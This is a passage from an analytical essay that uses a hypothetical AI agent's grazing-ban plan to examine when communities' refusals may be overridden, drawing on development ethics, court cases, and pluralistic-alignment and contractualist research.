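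| 90% | +$1.8 million | $0 |
| 95% | +$2.4 million | +$1.4 million |
| 99% | +$2.9 million | +$2.6 million |

Above 90%, a refusal still lowers the estimate but no longer changes the decision. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that an AI system can do as well as possible without ever waiting for a human's answer if the two want the same thing and the system already has all the human's relevant information.

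This calculation depends on the agent's confidence being accurate. If the agent reports 95% confidence after choosing the best-looking of 1,000 plans, the justified confidence may be much lower. The ministry could check how often the agent's earlier 95% forecasts came true. Until it has that record, it should give the herders' refusal more weight than the agent's reported confidence would imply.

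Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to reduce the advantage of local people because it can turn their know-how into data that a central office can use. This could weaken Hayek's case for leaving decisions to them. Their examples come mostly from business, where a large retailer can learn from detailed sales data things that only a local shopkeeper used to know. Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that AI could also give local people abilities that only headquarters used to have. Herders with their own AI system could test the ministry's flood model and explain where it goes wrong, which would make their refusal more informative.

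The herders could also become less well informed if they relied on the ministry's agent for advice. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which AI agents give people less reason to learn for themselves, and shared knowledge shrinks. If the herders asked the agent each morning where to graze, their opinion of its plan would increasingly repeat what it had told them.

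The agent therefore has a strong reason to consult the herders now, because they know things it does not, but that reason could become weak. If the agent eventually knew the slopes better than any herder, had an excellent record and could predict every objection, asking the herders would tell it nothing new. But a homeowner may refuse to sell a house even if the buyer knows more about it. If the herders' refusal still counts against the ban, it is because they have a claim to the pasture, which better forecasts do not weaken.

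## When refusal may be overridden

Overriding a refusal means carrying out a plan even though the people whose consent it needed have said no. A homeowner may refuse any buyer, for example, but in most countries the state can still take the house to build a railway, as long as it pays. Similarly, even if the herders have a strong claim to the pasture, something might outweigh it, though it is hard to say what.

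Development ethics, the branch of philosophy that studies aid and large public projects, has worked on this for more than half a century. Denis Goulet, one of its founders, argued in *The Cruel Choice* (1971) that development should leave people more able to direct their own lives, not just richer. Amartya Sen separates people's wellbeing from their agency, which is their ability to pursue goals they value, even ones that do them no good. A ban that made the herders richer could still reduce their agency. David Crocker's *Ethics of Global Development* (2008) ranks forms of participation by how much agency they allow, from listening to officials announce a decision, near the bottom, to working out together a decision that most of the participants can accept, at the top.

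But the people downstream also have agency, and theirs conflicts with the herders'. Penz, Drydyk and Bose's *Displacement by Development* (2011) tries to settle such conflicts. It describes a stalled debate between managerialists, who accept displacement as a cost of development and try to soften it, and movementists, who side with the social movements against dams and say that projects need the consent of the people they would displace. The book proposes a middle course, in which development is responsible only if it improves wellbeing, shares gains and losses fairly, gives people a part in decisions, and respects their culture, their rights and the environment. By this standard, a dam that raises national income by ruining the people in its way is irresponsible, however large the gain.

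On this view, people facing displacement have four rights, which *The Ethics of Economic Development and Human Displacement* (Gasper, 2014) summarises as the rights to hear good reasons, to avoid becoming victims, to share in the benefits, and to have real power in the process. They have no veto, but a court should be able to halt a project whose planners skip a step.

In *Displacement by Development*, Penz, Drydyk and Bose consider consent both too strong and too weak a test. It is too strong if it lets a rich suburb block a bus depot, and too weak if desperate people sign whatever a company offers them. The book derives its principles from a duty not to harm, and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether such a minimal duty can support so many rights. That criticism of the theory is fair, but someone could accept the four rights for other reasons.

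In *Ethical procedures* (2012), the chapter on who decides, Penz, Drydyk and Bose borrow the distinction between whether to fight and how to fight from the ethics of war. Applied to dams, the distinction means that generous resettlement cannot justify a useless project, and that burning people's houses is wrong even when the dam is vital.

### Six conditions

Philosophers, lenders and courts set much the same conditions for overriding a refusal. The grazing ban, as the ministry's agent designed it, meets only one of the six.

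| Condition | The grazing ban |
|---|---|
| A public purpose | Met: fewer floods and less dust for 100,000 people |
| No less harmful alternative | Doubtful: nobody has tried rotating closures |
| A fair share of the benefit | Not met: all the gains go downstream |
| A real say | Not met: the agent chose the ban before any herder heard of it |
| Full restoration of livelihoods | Not met: each herder loses $1,500 a year |
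| Independent review | Not met unless a court or similar body can stop the ministry |

Requiring a public purpose stops officials from taking land for their friends. But almost any project creates some jobs or tax revenue, so the requirement rules out few projects unless someone also asks how large and how likely the benefit is.

Planners should look for alternatives before overriding a refusal, since nobody should cause harm they could avoid. In the 1970s the US government wanted to build the Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have flooded the homeland of the Yavapai people. They refused to sell at any price, saying, "The land is our mother. You don't sell your mother." Gasper recounts that engineers then found a set of smaller dams that was just as attractive economically and displaced none of the Yavapai. But planners can always find one more option, so the search might never end. A sensible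 limit is that the more people stand to lose, the longer planners should search and the higher the cost they should accept. AI makes this condition more demanding, because a ministry with an agent that can compare 1,000 plans overnight has little excuse for comparing only three.

Sharing the benefit goes further than compensation, which at best leaves people as well off as they were before. Displaced people have a stronger claim to a special share of a project's benefits than the taxpayers who fund it, because taxes spread the burden over millions of people, while displacement concentrates it on the few who happened to live in the project's way.

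A real say is harder to define for people who have no veto. At a minimum, they should join before anyone has fixed the options, be able to propose their own, and get a response that a court can review. Officials may complain about the delay, and confident speakers may dominate the meetings. These problems are reasons to run the process well, but they also show that a say without a veto can easily become mere consultation.

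Full restoration is the condition governments most often fail to meet. The anthropologist Chris de Wet argues that resettlement is too complicated for anyone to guarantee it, even with money and good will. If so, a strict version of the condition would forbid nearly all displacement. De Wet would still allow projects for the greater public good, while admitting that some victims may never recover. His position concedes too much to planners. The state can often build the new livelihood before it takes the old one, as the Shuikou project did with its orchards. If it can't, it should need a much stronger reason to go ahead.

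Independent review guards against ministries judging their own plans. Its critics say judges know little about floods and nobody elected them. Governments also tend to regard themselves as independent, though people who have lost land to the state may disagree. Gasper reports that at the Tintaya copper mine in Peru, five Quechua-speaking communities agreed to negotiate with the company only if the central government stayed away. They set up joint commissions to investigate the mine's effects, which confirmed some of the communities' complaints and rejected others.

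### Smallpox in South Asia

In 1974, India recorded about 188,000 cases of smallpox and 31,000 deaths. Health workers were trying to eradicate the disease by finding every case and vaccinating everyone nearby, so a few refusals could keep an outbreak going. *Intimidation, Coercion and Resistance in the Final Stages of the South Asian Smallpox Eradication Campaign* (1995), by the historian Paul Greenough, includes accounts of some of them using force. An American doctor in Bangladesh described chasing villagers who ran away and breaking down the doors of those who hid. In the Indian state of Bihar, a team with police burst into the house of Mohan Singh, a leader of the Ho people, at night and vaccinated the family by force. Singh told them that only God could decide who fell ill and that it had been his duty to resist, and then gave them food from his garden.

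India had its last case of smallpox in May 1975, and Bangladesh had its last that October. The disease killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, but nobody has died of it since 1978.

Coercion does not account for all of that. *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication* describes force as the exception, but says that officials planned it carefully with police and soldiers and later played it down. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* reports that communities generally supported the programme. The epidemiologist William Foege thought that people in Nigeria came for vaccination mainly because they trusted their own leaders. In Bangladesh, vaccinators annoyed villagers by arriving during a cholera epidemic with nothing to treat it. If they had brought cholera medicine, they might have persuaded some of the people they chased.

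Forced vaccination is still easier to justify than most overrides. The vaccine protected the people who refused it as well as those they could have infected. It caused a sore arm and carried roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death, but did not disrupt their homes or work. But the people whom the teams held down had no say and nobody to appeal to, and there were gentler ways to enforce the rule. The programme also posted guards at infected houses, and in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that punished refusal of vaccination with a $5 fine. Compulsion near an outbreak was probably justified, but breaking down doors at night seems justified only if guards and fines would have failed. Greenough also warned that the resentment could make people resist the next vaccination campaign.

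### Homes in New London

New London, a struggling city in Connecticut, approved a plan in 2000 to redevelop 90 acres next to a new research centre the drug company Pfizer was building. The city hoped that a hotel, offices, shops and new homes would bring more than 1,000 jobs and higher tax revenue. Nine owners, who held 15 properties between them, refused to sell, and nobody claimed that their houses were in bad condition. One of the owners, Wilhelmina Dery, had lived in her house since she was born there in 1918.

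The US Constitution lets governments take property for "public use" if they pay for it. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that economic development counts as public use. Justice Stevens, for the majority, relied on the city's careful planning and on a long tradition of leaving such judgments to elected officials. Justice O'Connor objected that the state could now replace any home with something that brings in more tax. Justice Thomas added that the losses would fall mostly on poor communities, which have the least political power.

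The developer never raised the money. Pfizer announced in 2009 that it was leaving, and the land where the houses had stood stayed empty for more than a decade. Susette Kelo, the owner the case is named after, settled for about $442,000, several times the original valuation. More than 40 states tightened their laws on taking property.

The owners had asked the court to require reasonable certainty that the promised benefits would arrive, and the majority declined. The judges checked that the city had a plan, but not whether it was likely to work. The grazing ban would also pass such a review, since an AI agent can produce a plan that looks very careful. One failed project does not prove that cities should never take land for development, but this city could have waited for a developer with money before it took anyone's home, or promised to return the land if nobody built on it.

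### Wind turbines on Fosen

South Sámi herders have used the mountains of Fosen, a peninsula in central Norway, as winter pasture for reindeer since before the sixteenth century. Two groups herd there, each made up of three families or individuals, with at most 2,100 reindeer in total. In 2010 the country's energy directorate licensed two wind farms on Fosen, Storheia and Roan, which eventually had 151 turbines between them. Both groups of herders appealed, but the ministry upheld the licences in 2013. Construction began in 2016, while the courts were still considering the case. In 2018 the United Nations asked Norway to stop work at Storheia until the court case was over, and the government refused.

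All 11 judges of the Supreme Court of Norway agreed in *HR-2021-1975-S* (2021) that the licences were invalid, because the turbines violated the herders' right to enjoy their culture under article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. According to the Norwegian National Human Rights Institution's *About the wind farms on Fosen and the Supreme Court judgment*, Sámi parties had never before won a development case there on human rights grounds.

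The court accepted that Norway needs clean power and that the planners had consulted the herders closely and changed some details for them, but held that neither point was decisive. A government may not weigh article 27 against the interests of the majority, since the right exists to protect minorities from majorities. The court indicated that exceptions might be allowed in a public emergency, or where the right conflicts with another basic right, possibly including the right to a healthy environment. It found no such conflict on Fosen. The directorate had considered several sites in 2009 and chosen the Fosen sites partly because their planning was further along, so Norway could apparently have had its wind power with less harm to herders.

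A lower court had tried to save the licences by awarding each group about 44.6 million kroner, mostly to feed reindeer in winter. Half the herd would have spent some 90 days a year in pens, which nobody had tried in Norway. The Supreme Court thought this too uncertain to count as a remedy.

The turbines kept running while the government apologised in March 2023, after large protests, and a state mediator negotiated two settlements. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Agreement between Sør-Fosen Sijte and Fosen Vind* (2023), the southern herders accept the Storheia turbines until the licence period ends and can then veto any extension. The state promised to look for extra winter pasture elsewhere. The company pays the herders seven million kroner a year for 25 years, according to the Indigenous news outlet ICT. Discounted at 5% a year, the payments were worth about 99 million kroner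 at the start, roughly twice the lower court's award. The northern herders settled on similar terms three months later, as the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Agreement between Nord-Fosen siida and Roan Vind* (2024) describes.

Leif Arne Jåma, the southern herders' leader, welcomed the security that the agreement gave them. But when they consented, the turbines were already standing and the government had left a unanimous ruling unenforced for two years. Refusing would not have brought the old pasture back any time soon. The wind company, Aneo, says the northern herders consented much earlier. Its *Facts about the "Fosen Case"* states that they agreed in writing, by 2016, that the Roan licence was valid and that only the amount of compensation was in dispute. They had appealed against that licence before, so they may have concluded that they could not stop it.

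Five years after the ruling, Jåma compared the decades of uncertainty to walking with a nail in his foot (Dunfjeld-Mølnvik and Eira, *Fem år siden Fosen-dommen*, 2026). The state had aimed to provide the new pasture by the winter of 2026–27. Consultants have found a suitable area further south, but Vogt and Alnes report strong opposition there and possible harm to neighbouring herders and wild reindeer in *Rapport fra Norconsult om Fosenreinen forteller om mulige konsekvenser og interessekonflikt* (2026). Norway may therefore have to override another community's objections to compensate the one it has already overridden.

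The main lesson is that courts can rarely restore what people have lost if they rule after construction. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Hålogaland lagmannsrett*, an appeal court has since found the licence for another large Norwegian wind farm, Øyfjellet, invalid because officials had not properly investigated its effects, and that farm is also still running. The ministry in the pasture case should therefore not close any slopes until the herders' appeals are over.

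### Data centres

AI depends on data centres, which some communities refuse to host. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centres in the United States, estimated that local resistance had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected Project Blue, a large data centre planned for the Arizona desert. The developer switched to a cooling system that uses much less water and pursued the project outside the city.

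Opposition has grown since then. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reports that 61% of 1,320 US adults opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% a few months earlier, and 14% supported them. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that opposition to data centres within three miles of people's homes had risen from 28% in January to 50% in October. Right after the November midterm elections, 57% of voters said they would oppose a data centre locally, according to Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*.

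National polls do not show what a particular town wants, and public meetings are not much better. About 90% of comments on data centres at local government meetings are negative (Udinmwen, 2026, *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S*), but people who are content tend to stay at home. At a rally in Westfield, Massachusetts, about a hundred tradesmen who supported a data centre outnumbered just over a dozen residents who opposed it (Paleologopoulos, 2026, *As Westfield data center permit vote looms*). A council that judged local opinion by attendance at that rally would have reached the opposite conclusion from the polls.

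Developers complain that people want AI but not the buildings it runs in. The Annenberg survey partly supports this complaint, because frequent AI users are more optimistic about AI but oppose local data centres just as much as everyone else. But only 18% of Americans expect AI to be good for the country over the next decade, and 39% expect it to be bad. Many opponents therefore doubt that the benefit exists, rather than wanting it while leaving the burdens to others.

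The case for overriding these refusals is weak for now. A data centre can go in many places, so one town's refusal does the country little harm. After the refusal in Tucson, the developer came back with a design that uses less water. Companies can also pay for agreement. President Trump has urged them to offer communities a "dividend" and says that unpopular projects became extremely popular after such deals, though he gave no figures. The danger is that only the poorest towns will accept. A statewide ban can also override local wishes, as New York's one-year moratorium does in towns that want a data centre.

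If every suitable town refused a data centre, the case for overriding a refusal would be stronger, as it would for a hospital or a power line. Somebody would still have to show that the public needs more data centres, which most people do not yet accept.

### Protecting a home and harming a neighbour

A refusal can deny other people a benefit, or it can let the person who refuses go on harming them. One way to tell the difference is to imagine the land with no people and no project. If the Niyamgiri hills were empty and nobody mined them, Vedanta would have no more bauxite than it has now, so the Dongria Kondh don't harm the company by living there. If the upper pastures were empty, the valley would flood less. The herders' refusal protects their homes but also prolongs the harm to people downstream, much as a person with smallpox who refuses quarantine puts the neighbours at risk.

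In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase objected that such harms run in both directions. Stray cattle damage a neighbour's crops, but fencing the cattle in costs their owner money, and there would be no damage without the crops. Coase was right that both sides contribute, but it can still matter who came first and what they knew. People who built on a flood plain below an ancient pasture have a weaker complaint than people whose village began to flood only when the herds doubled.

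Even where a refusal harms others, it should be overridden only as far as needed to stop the harm. Suppose that the steepest quarter of the pasture causes two-thirds of the floods and dust. Closing only that quarter would bring the people downstream $4 million a year and cost the herders $750,000, if their losses were proportional to the area. The basin's net gain would be $3.25 million, more than the $3 million from the full ban. Each person downstream could pay $7.50 to compensate the herders and still be $32.50 better off. The ministry could fairly insist on a closure like this, with compensation, on much weaker grounds than it would need to take the whole pasture.

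### Emergencies and losses that last

If a lake above the valley is about to burst its banks, officials may order everyone out within the hour without waiting for an assembly. There is no time to ask, many people could die, and those who leave can usually come back. Under the International Covenant, a state may suspend some rights, including article 27, only in an officially declared emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and only as far as the situation strictly requires.

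Governments tend to apply the emergency exception too broadly. A flood that returns every spring is serious, but the ministry has all winter to talk to the herders. Climate change is more urgent than most problems governments deal with, yet there was time to compare sites for the wind farms on Fosen. An emergency may justify closing a slope for a month, but not permanently abolishing the herders' rights to it.

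Permanent losses call for more caution because nobody can reverse them. The agent earlier estimated an 80% chance that the ban is worth $3 million a year and a 20% chance that it costs $9 million a year. Over 20 years, an irreversible ban has an expected value of 0.8 × $60 million − 0.2 × $180 million, or $12 million. If the ministry instead spends a year testing the ban on a few slopes, learns for certain whether it is beneficial, and goes ahead only if it is, the expected value is 0.8 × $57 million, or $45.6 million. Waiting costs the basin $3 million if the ban is beneficial and saves it $180 million if the ban is harmful. A real test would be less conclusive, but it would not have to be very accurate to justify a year's delay.

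Delay can also cause permanent losses. If vaccination is put off for a year to allow better consultation, children may die of smallpox in the meantime. So irreversibility is not always a reason to respect a refusal, but it is in the pasture case, where waiting costs each person downstream at most 1% of a year's income.

### Never, or always?

Some people hold that nobody may ever override an Indigenous people's refusal. The aid organisation Oxfam Australia has argued that the right to free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) follows from basic human rights and therefore "cannot be overridden" for the national interest, Gasper reports. On this view, the Yavapai or the Sámi are more like a neighbouring country than like private landowners, and a country may refuse a dam on its territory even if the dam would do a lot of good. A practical argument for the same position is that the majority decides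 what counts as an exception, and majorities have often found exceptions when they wanted the land.

Mohan Singh's refusal of smallpox vaccination is a hard case for this position. He belonged to the Ho, an Indigenous people, and refused for religious reasons, but smallpox could have spread from his village to others that had no part in the decision. Defenders can reply that FPIC concerns land and projects, not infection. That reply is sound, but defenders who make it concede that preventing serious harm to others can justify overriding a refusal, even when providing a benefit cannot. Similarly, countries don't have an unlimited right to flood their neighbours.

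On one view, no locality has a veto. Penz, Drydyk and Bose defend a moderate version, and Penz wrote that rights can defeat a plan even when officials have approved it in the public interest. All three share the utilitarian worry that local vetoes would block every large project, but utilitarians would override any refusal that lowers total welfare. Even under the moderate version, people without a veto have little to bargain with. The Yavapai got a better plan because they could stop the first one.

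It seems best to treat the two kinds of community differently. An Indigenous people with its own claim to govern the land should be able to refuse a project that merely benefits others, and a government should override it only to prevent grave harm to other people's basic rights when nothing milder would work. An ordinary town has no such claim, so the state may override it for a large public benefit, but only if all six conditions hold. The full grazing ban fails both tests.

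### Who may override

A good plan does not give just anyone the authority to impose it. If a rich neighbour had seized Susette Kelo's house, paid her twice its value and opened a free clinic there, the neighbour would still have been a thief, even if the clinic did more good than anything New London planned.

Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that power over others is tolerable only if they can effectively contest it. For a power as drastic as taking people's land, it also seems necessary that voters can remove whoever uses it and that someone must pay compensation if it is used wrongly. Norway had all of these safeguards and still took more than a decade to remedy part of the wrong on Fosen. A ministry that nobody can sue or vote out has a much weaker claim to override anyone, and using a more accurate AI model does not strengthen that claim.

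The best argument that an AI system could itself hold the authority to override a refusal comes from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if people who follow its instructions do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, than they would by relying on their own judgment. An AI system that predicted floods far better than anyone in the basin might meet that standard for deciding when to evacuate. But Raz added that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Whether to give up one's home and work is surely one of those matters.

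An AI agent could meet some of the other requirements. A herder could appeal against its decisions to a court, and officials could switch it off. Lawmakers could also make it liable in a limited sense by requiring every such agent to carry insurance, since companies own property and pay damages even though they have no feelings. Insurance would compensate the herders, but it would not give anyone the same reason to be careful that a fine gives a company, whose owners lose money and whose managers may lose their jobs. An AI agent has no savings or career to lose, so the penalty has to reach the people who put it in charge.

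Australia's automated welfare scheme, known as Robodebt, wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people before the government abandoned it in 2020. Victims got refunds because they could sue the government. A public inquiry could also question the ministers and officials responsible, which would have been impossible if the software had held the power in its own right.

An elected assembly could still let an agent close a slope for a week whenever the landslide risk exceeds a level the assembly has set. The assembly would answer for that rule, and a herder could challenge it. Ending grazing permanently requires a judgment about whose losses matter more, and whoever makes it must be someone the herders can take to court and the whole basin can vote out.

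## Pluralistic alignment and what it leaves unsettled

The ministry might hope to avoid a conflict with the herders by using an AI agent that takes their values into account from the start. Pluralistic alignment research aims to make AI systems reflect many people's differing values rather than a single average. It could help the agent describe the dispute fairly and find plans that both sides can accept. But the agent must still either close the pasture or leave it open, and somebody has to choose the rule that turns 102,000 people's values into one decision.

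### Why averaged ratings favour the majority

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters often disagree, but the reward model usually gives each answer a single score, so it treats their disagreement as noise.

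Suppose everyone in the basin compared an answer that recommends the grazing ban with one that opposes it. About 69% would choose the first, again counting the 300 herders who do not refuse as supporters. The reward model would score that answer higher, and training would push the language model towards recommending the ban nearly every time, rather than 69% of the time. Each rater's choice would count the same, whether the ban took away their livelihood or earned them $60.

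Adding a compromise does not help the herders much. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that pooling many people's comparisons in this way is equivalent to a Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose the options are the full ban, rotating closures and no limits on grazing. The ban's 70,300 supporters rank rotating closures second, and everyone else ranks them first and the ban last. The ban still wins, by 140,600 points to 133,700. If the 300 herders joined the other 1,700, the ban would still win, by 140,000 to 134,000.

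There is some evidence that alignment training narrows the range of opinion in a model's answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers to opinion surveys with people's answers, using a distance that is zero when the two patterns match exactly. After alignment training, the distance from the American public rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for one version of Meta's Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma. For comparison, the American and Japanese publics were 0.26 apart. GPT-3 barely changed on the same questions, and on a personality test its later version was closer to people. These models are now old, so the size of the effect may differ today.

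### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues proposed three ways for a model to reflect disagreement, and later researchers have mostly kept their terms.

A model has Overton pluralism if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. The term refers to the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. In the pasture case, the agent would set out the arguments for the ban, for rotating closures and for leaving the herders alone. That would be useful to officials, but what they see would depend on how much support a view needs to be included. If a developer kept only views held by at least 5% of the basin's population, the agent would still include opposition to the ban, because many people downstream share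 it. But it could leave out the herders' own reasons, such as family graves on the pasture, because herders are only 2% of the population.

Steerable pluralism means that a model can faithfully adopt a viewpoint that somebody specifies. A herder could use it to draft an objection, and an official could use it to prepare for a meeting with the herders. But a model told to answer "as a herder" may produce an outsider's stereotype of one. Steering also doesn't settle what the agent should do, because whoever steers it makes that decision, and in the pasture case that is the ministry.

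Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as some population would. The agent would recommend the ban in 69 runs out of 100 if that population is the whole basin, but in 15 if it is the herders. Someone therefore has to solve the boundary problem before the developer can begin.

The agent can close the pasture only once, so acting on this distribution would mean holding a lottery. Sorensen and colleagues say that such randomness is undesirable when people need tight control over a model's behaviour, and cancelling 2,000 herders' access to their pasture looks like such a case. A lottery can be defended because it gives the losing side of a vote some chance of winning. But nearly all of the herders' 31% chance would come from people downstream who also have doubts. If the 1,700 herders were the only opponents, their chance would be 1.7%.

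### What researchers have tested

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed 70 works available by mid-October 2026. Only 29 met their requirement to specify both what a model should do with disagreement and which real people it should represent. Some tested several combinations of the two, so the survey counts 38 combinations, of which 18 concern distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and 4 Overton pluralism. None of those four tested whether a model covers the views of a particular country or subgroup. The counts depend on the survey's search and criteria, but they suggest that researchers have paid little attention to whether a model asked for a range of views includes those that a small group actually holds.

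Presenting a range of views has at least become easier. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do it, while an earlier method needed separate models for different communities and another model to merge their answers.

Wu and Bodhwani also show that a model can match a population perfectly while being badly wrong about the groups within it. This is a serious problem for a group as small as the herders. Suppose a model got their views backwards and predicted that 85% of them favour the ban. It would estimate support across the basin at 70.3%, when the true figure is 68.9%. A developer who checked only the total would find an error of 1.4 percentage points and probably be satisfied.

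Measuring the herders' support separately requires a survey designed for that purpose. A random sample of 1,000 people in the basin would include about 20 herders. Even if all of them answered honestly, the margin of error on their support would be about 16 percentage points.

A model could also predict every answer correctly and still misunderstand the reasons. One herder may refuse because of the graves and another because the flats are too small, and a larger flat would satisfy only the second. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that ranking people's preferences loses this information. They propose "thick models of value", which would record what people care about and why, though they describe the approach as still mostly theoretical. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found a related problem in models that make decisions for organisations. In one domain,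 models reached similarly accurate decisions but scored very differently on whether they had followed the intended process. An agent might reject the ban because of a flood forecast or because the herders refused, and the ministry could not tell which from that one decision, only from what the agent did when the forecast changed.

### Rules for reaching one decision

AI agents make these problems harder to avoid. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (*Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, 2026) point out that agents carry out tasks in many steps and delegate parts of them, so designers must specify how an agent resolves conflicts and when it should involve people again. They also warn that patterns of opinion partly reflect existing inequalities. For example, if many people downstream work for the ministry, some may support its plan because they depend on it for their jobs.

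Four rules for resolving the conflict give different answers in the pasture case, even though all of them use the same facts.

| Rule | How it decides | The grazing ban |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | More than half the votes | Passes with 69% |
| Weighted sum | Adds up gains and losses, each multiplied by a weight | Passes if every dollar has equal weight, fails if a herder's dollar counts more than double |
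| Worst-off first | Chooses the plan under which the poorest person has the most | Fails, because the lowest income would fall from $2,000 to $500 |
| Proportional veto | Lets a group strike out a share of the options just under its share of the population | Survives the veto of the 1,700 herders unless there are more than 60 options |

A 1955 theorem by Harsanyi gives the weighted sum some support. Suppose everyone's preferences obey the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, the agent's do too, and the agent prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the agent must act as if it were maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, it also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about what will happen, which is unlikely if the herders doubt the ministry's flood forecast.

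Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas that runs from a plain average to putting the worst-off first:

W = ( (1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is the welfare of person i, n is the number of people, and α sets how heavily the formula penalizes inequality. At α = 0, W is the average. At α = 1, it is the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit, only the worst-off person's welfare matters. If each person's welfare equals their income, the ban wins only when α is below about 0.41. Somebody would still have to choose α, however accurately the agent measured everyone's income.

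A rule that puts the worst-off first protects the herders only while they are the poorest people affected. Suppose one person downstream lives on $400 a year, and the ban would raise that to $460 while the herders' incomes would fall to $500. The poorest person in the basin would be better off with the ban, so the rule would require it, even though the herders would lose $3 million a year.

The proportional veto, which the economist Hervé Moulin designed to protect minorities, sounds like a better fit, but it would give the 1,700 herders who refuse little protection if everyone's vote counted equally. In *The Proportional Veto Principle* (1981), a group with a quarter of the votes can block slightly less than a quarter of the options. The 1,700 are only one-sixtieth of the basin, so they could not block either option if the choice were ban or no ban. If the agent offered 1,000 plans, they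 could block 16, but a ministry that wanted the ban could include 17 versions of it. If votes were proportional to the dollars at stake, the 1,700 could block one plan out of four.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a different kind of veto for some cases. If most users would enjoy an AI system that copies published stories, the authors who own the copyright might still have a right to refuse. Their veto would rest on their claim to the stories, however few of them there are. The herders are asking for a similar veto. An aggregation rule could include one, but somebody would first have to decide, outside the rule, that the herders' claim to the pasture gives them a right to refuse.

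### Norms that everyone could accept

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with norms that everyone with a stake in it would negotiate for its particular role, instead of aiming for a total. They argue that people's values are often impossible to compare on one scale, and that nobody should expect a company or government to build a machine that serves all of humanity impartially. Their approach is contractualist, meaning that it bases rules on what people could agree to. They want each person to have good reason to accept the rules, even if some would have preferred different ones.

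This seems more promising for the basin than choosing α. The herders and the people downstream may never agree on what the pasture is worth, but they might agree that the agent must publish its flood forecasts, that it may not cancel a permit while an appeal is pending, and that nobody loses grazing before receiving another source of income. People downstream could accept such rules partly because they might need the same protection when a later plan affects their own homes.

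But if the two sides don't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let each use its own AI system where the effects on others are small. A grazing ban has large effects on others, and in such cases they mainly hope people will negotiate to avoid the worst outcomes. They also allow developers to use norms that people would hypothetically agree to, so that people don't have to negotiate constantly.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. Getting everyone together to negotiate is slow and expensive, so they suggest that an AI system should approximate the agreement that people would reach. It could apply an existing rule in a routine case, simulate a negotiation in an unusual one, and arrange a real negotiation when neither method is adequate. One definition of the ideal agreement, which they take from the mathematician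 John Nash, is the arrangement that maximises the product of everyone's gains compared with having no deal.

Nash's solution rules out imposing the ban without compensation, because the herders would be better off with no deal. If income were all that mattered and the people downstream could pay compensation, Nash's solution would share the $3 million surplus equally among all 102,000 people. Each herder would receive $1,529 a year, which would cover the $1,500 loss and leave a gain of $29, the same as everyone else's. But if the herders negotiated as one party and the people downstream as another, each side would get half the surplus, or $750 per herder and $15 per person downstream. A designer who counts groups instead of individuals therefore makes each herder's gain about 25 times larger.

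What happens without a deal matters even more. If grazing would continue, any agreement must leave the herders with at least $2,000 a year. If the ministry would impose the ban, they start from $500, and an offer of another $100 counts as a gain. Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free of coercion, which should exclude an agreement made under that threat. But to apply this condition, the agent needs to know whether the ministry is entitled to impose the ban, which is the question the agreement was supposed to answer.

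Levine and colleagues tested whether models could follow their approach. They wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague who cannot be reached. In half the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right, while models told to follow rules often got these harder cases wrong. Models told to choose between the two methods did well with less computation.

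But the test doesn't show that real owners would have consented. Levine and colleagues decided the correct answers themselves, and in the harder cases they based them on the result that a simulated negotiation should reach. Models told to simulate a negotiation therefore had an advantage.

A more basic problem with the formula for choosing a method is that it gives no separate weight to whether the herders had the chance to refuse. It weighs the expected benefit of the agreement against the resources each method uses, so a real negotiation is worthwhile only if it improves the result enough to justify those resources. An agent that was confident about the herders' interests would skip the negotiation. Levine and colleagues do say that real bargaining is especially important in new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement, which describes the pasture case well. Their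 example of a good exception to a rule also depends on real consent, since all the neighbours have agreed to a late New Year's Eve party in a town that bans noise after 10 p.m.

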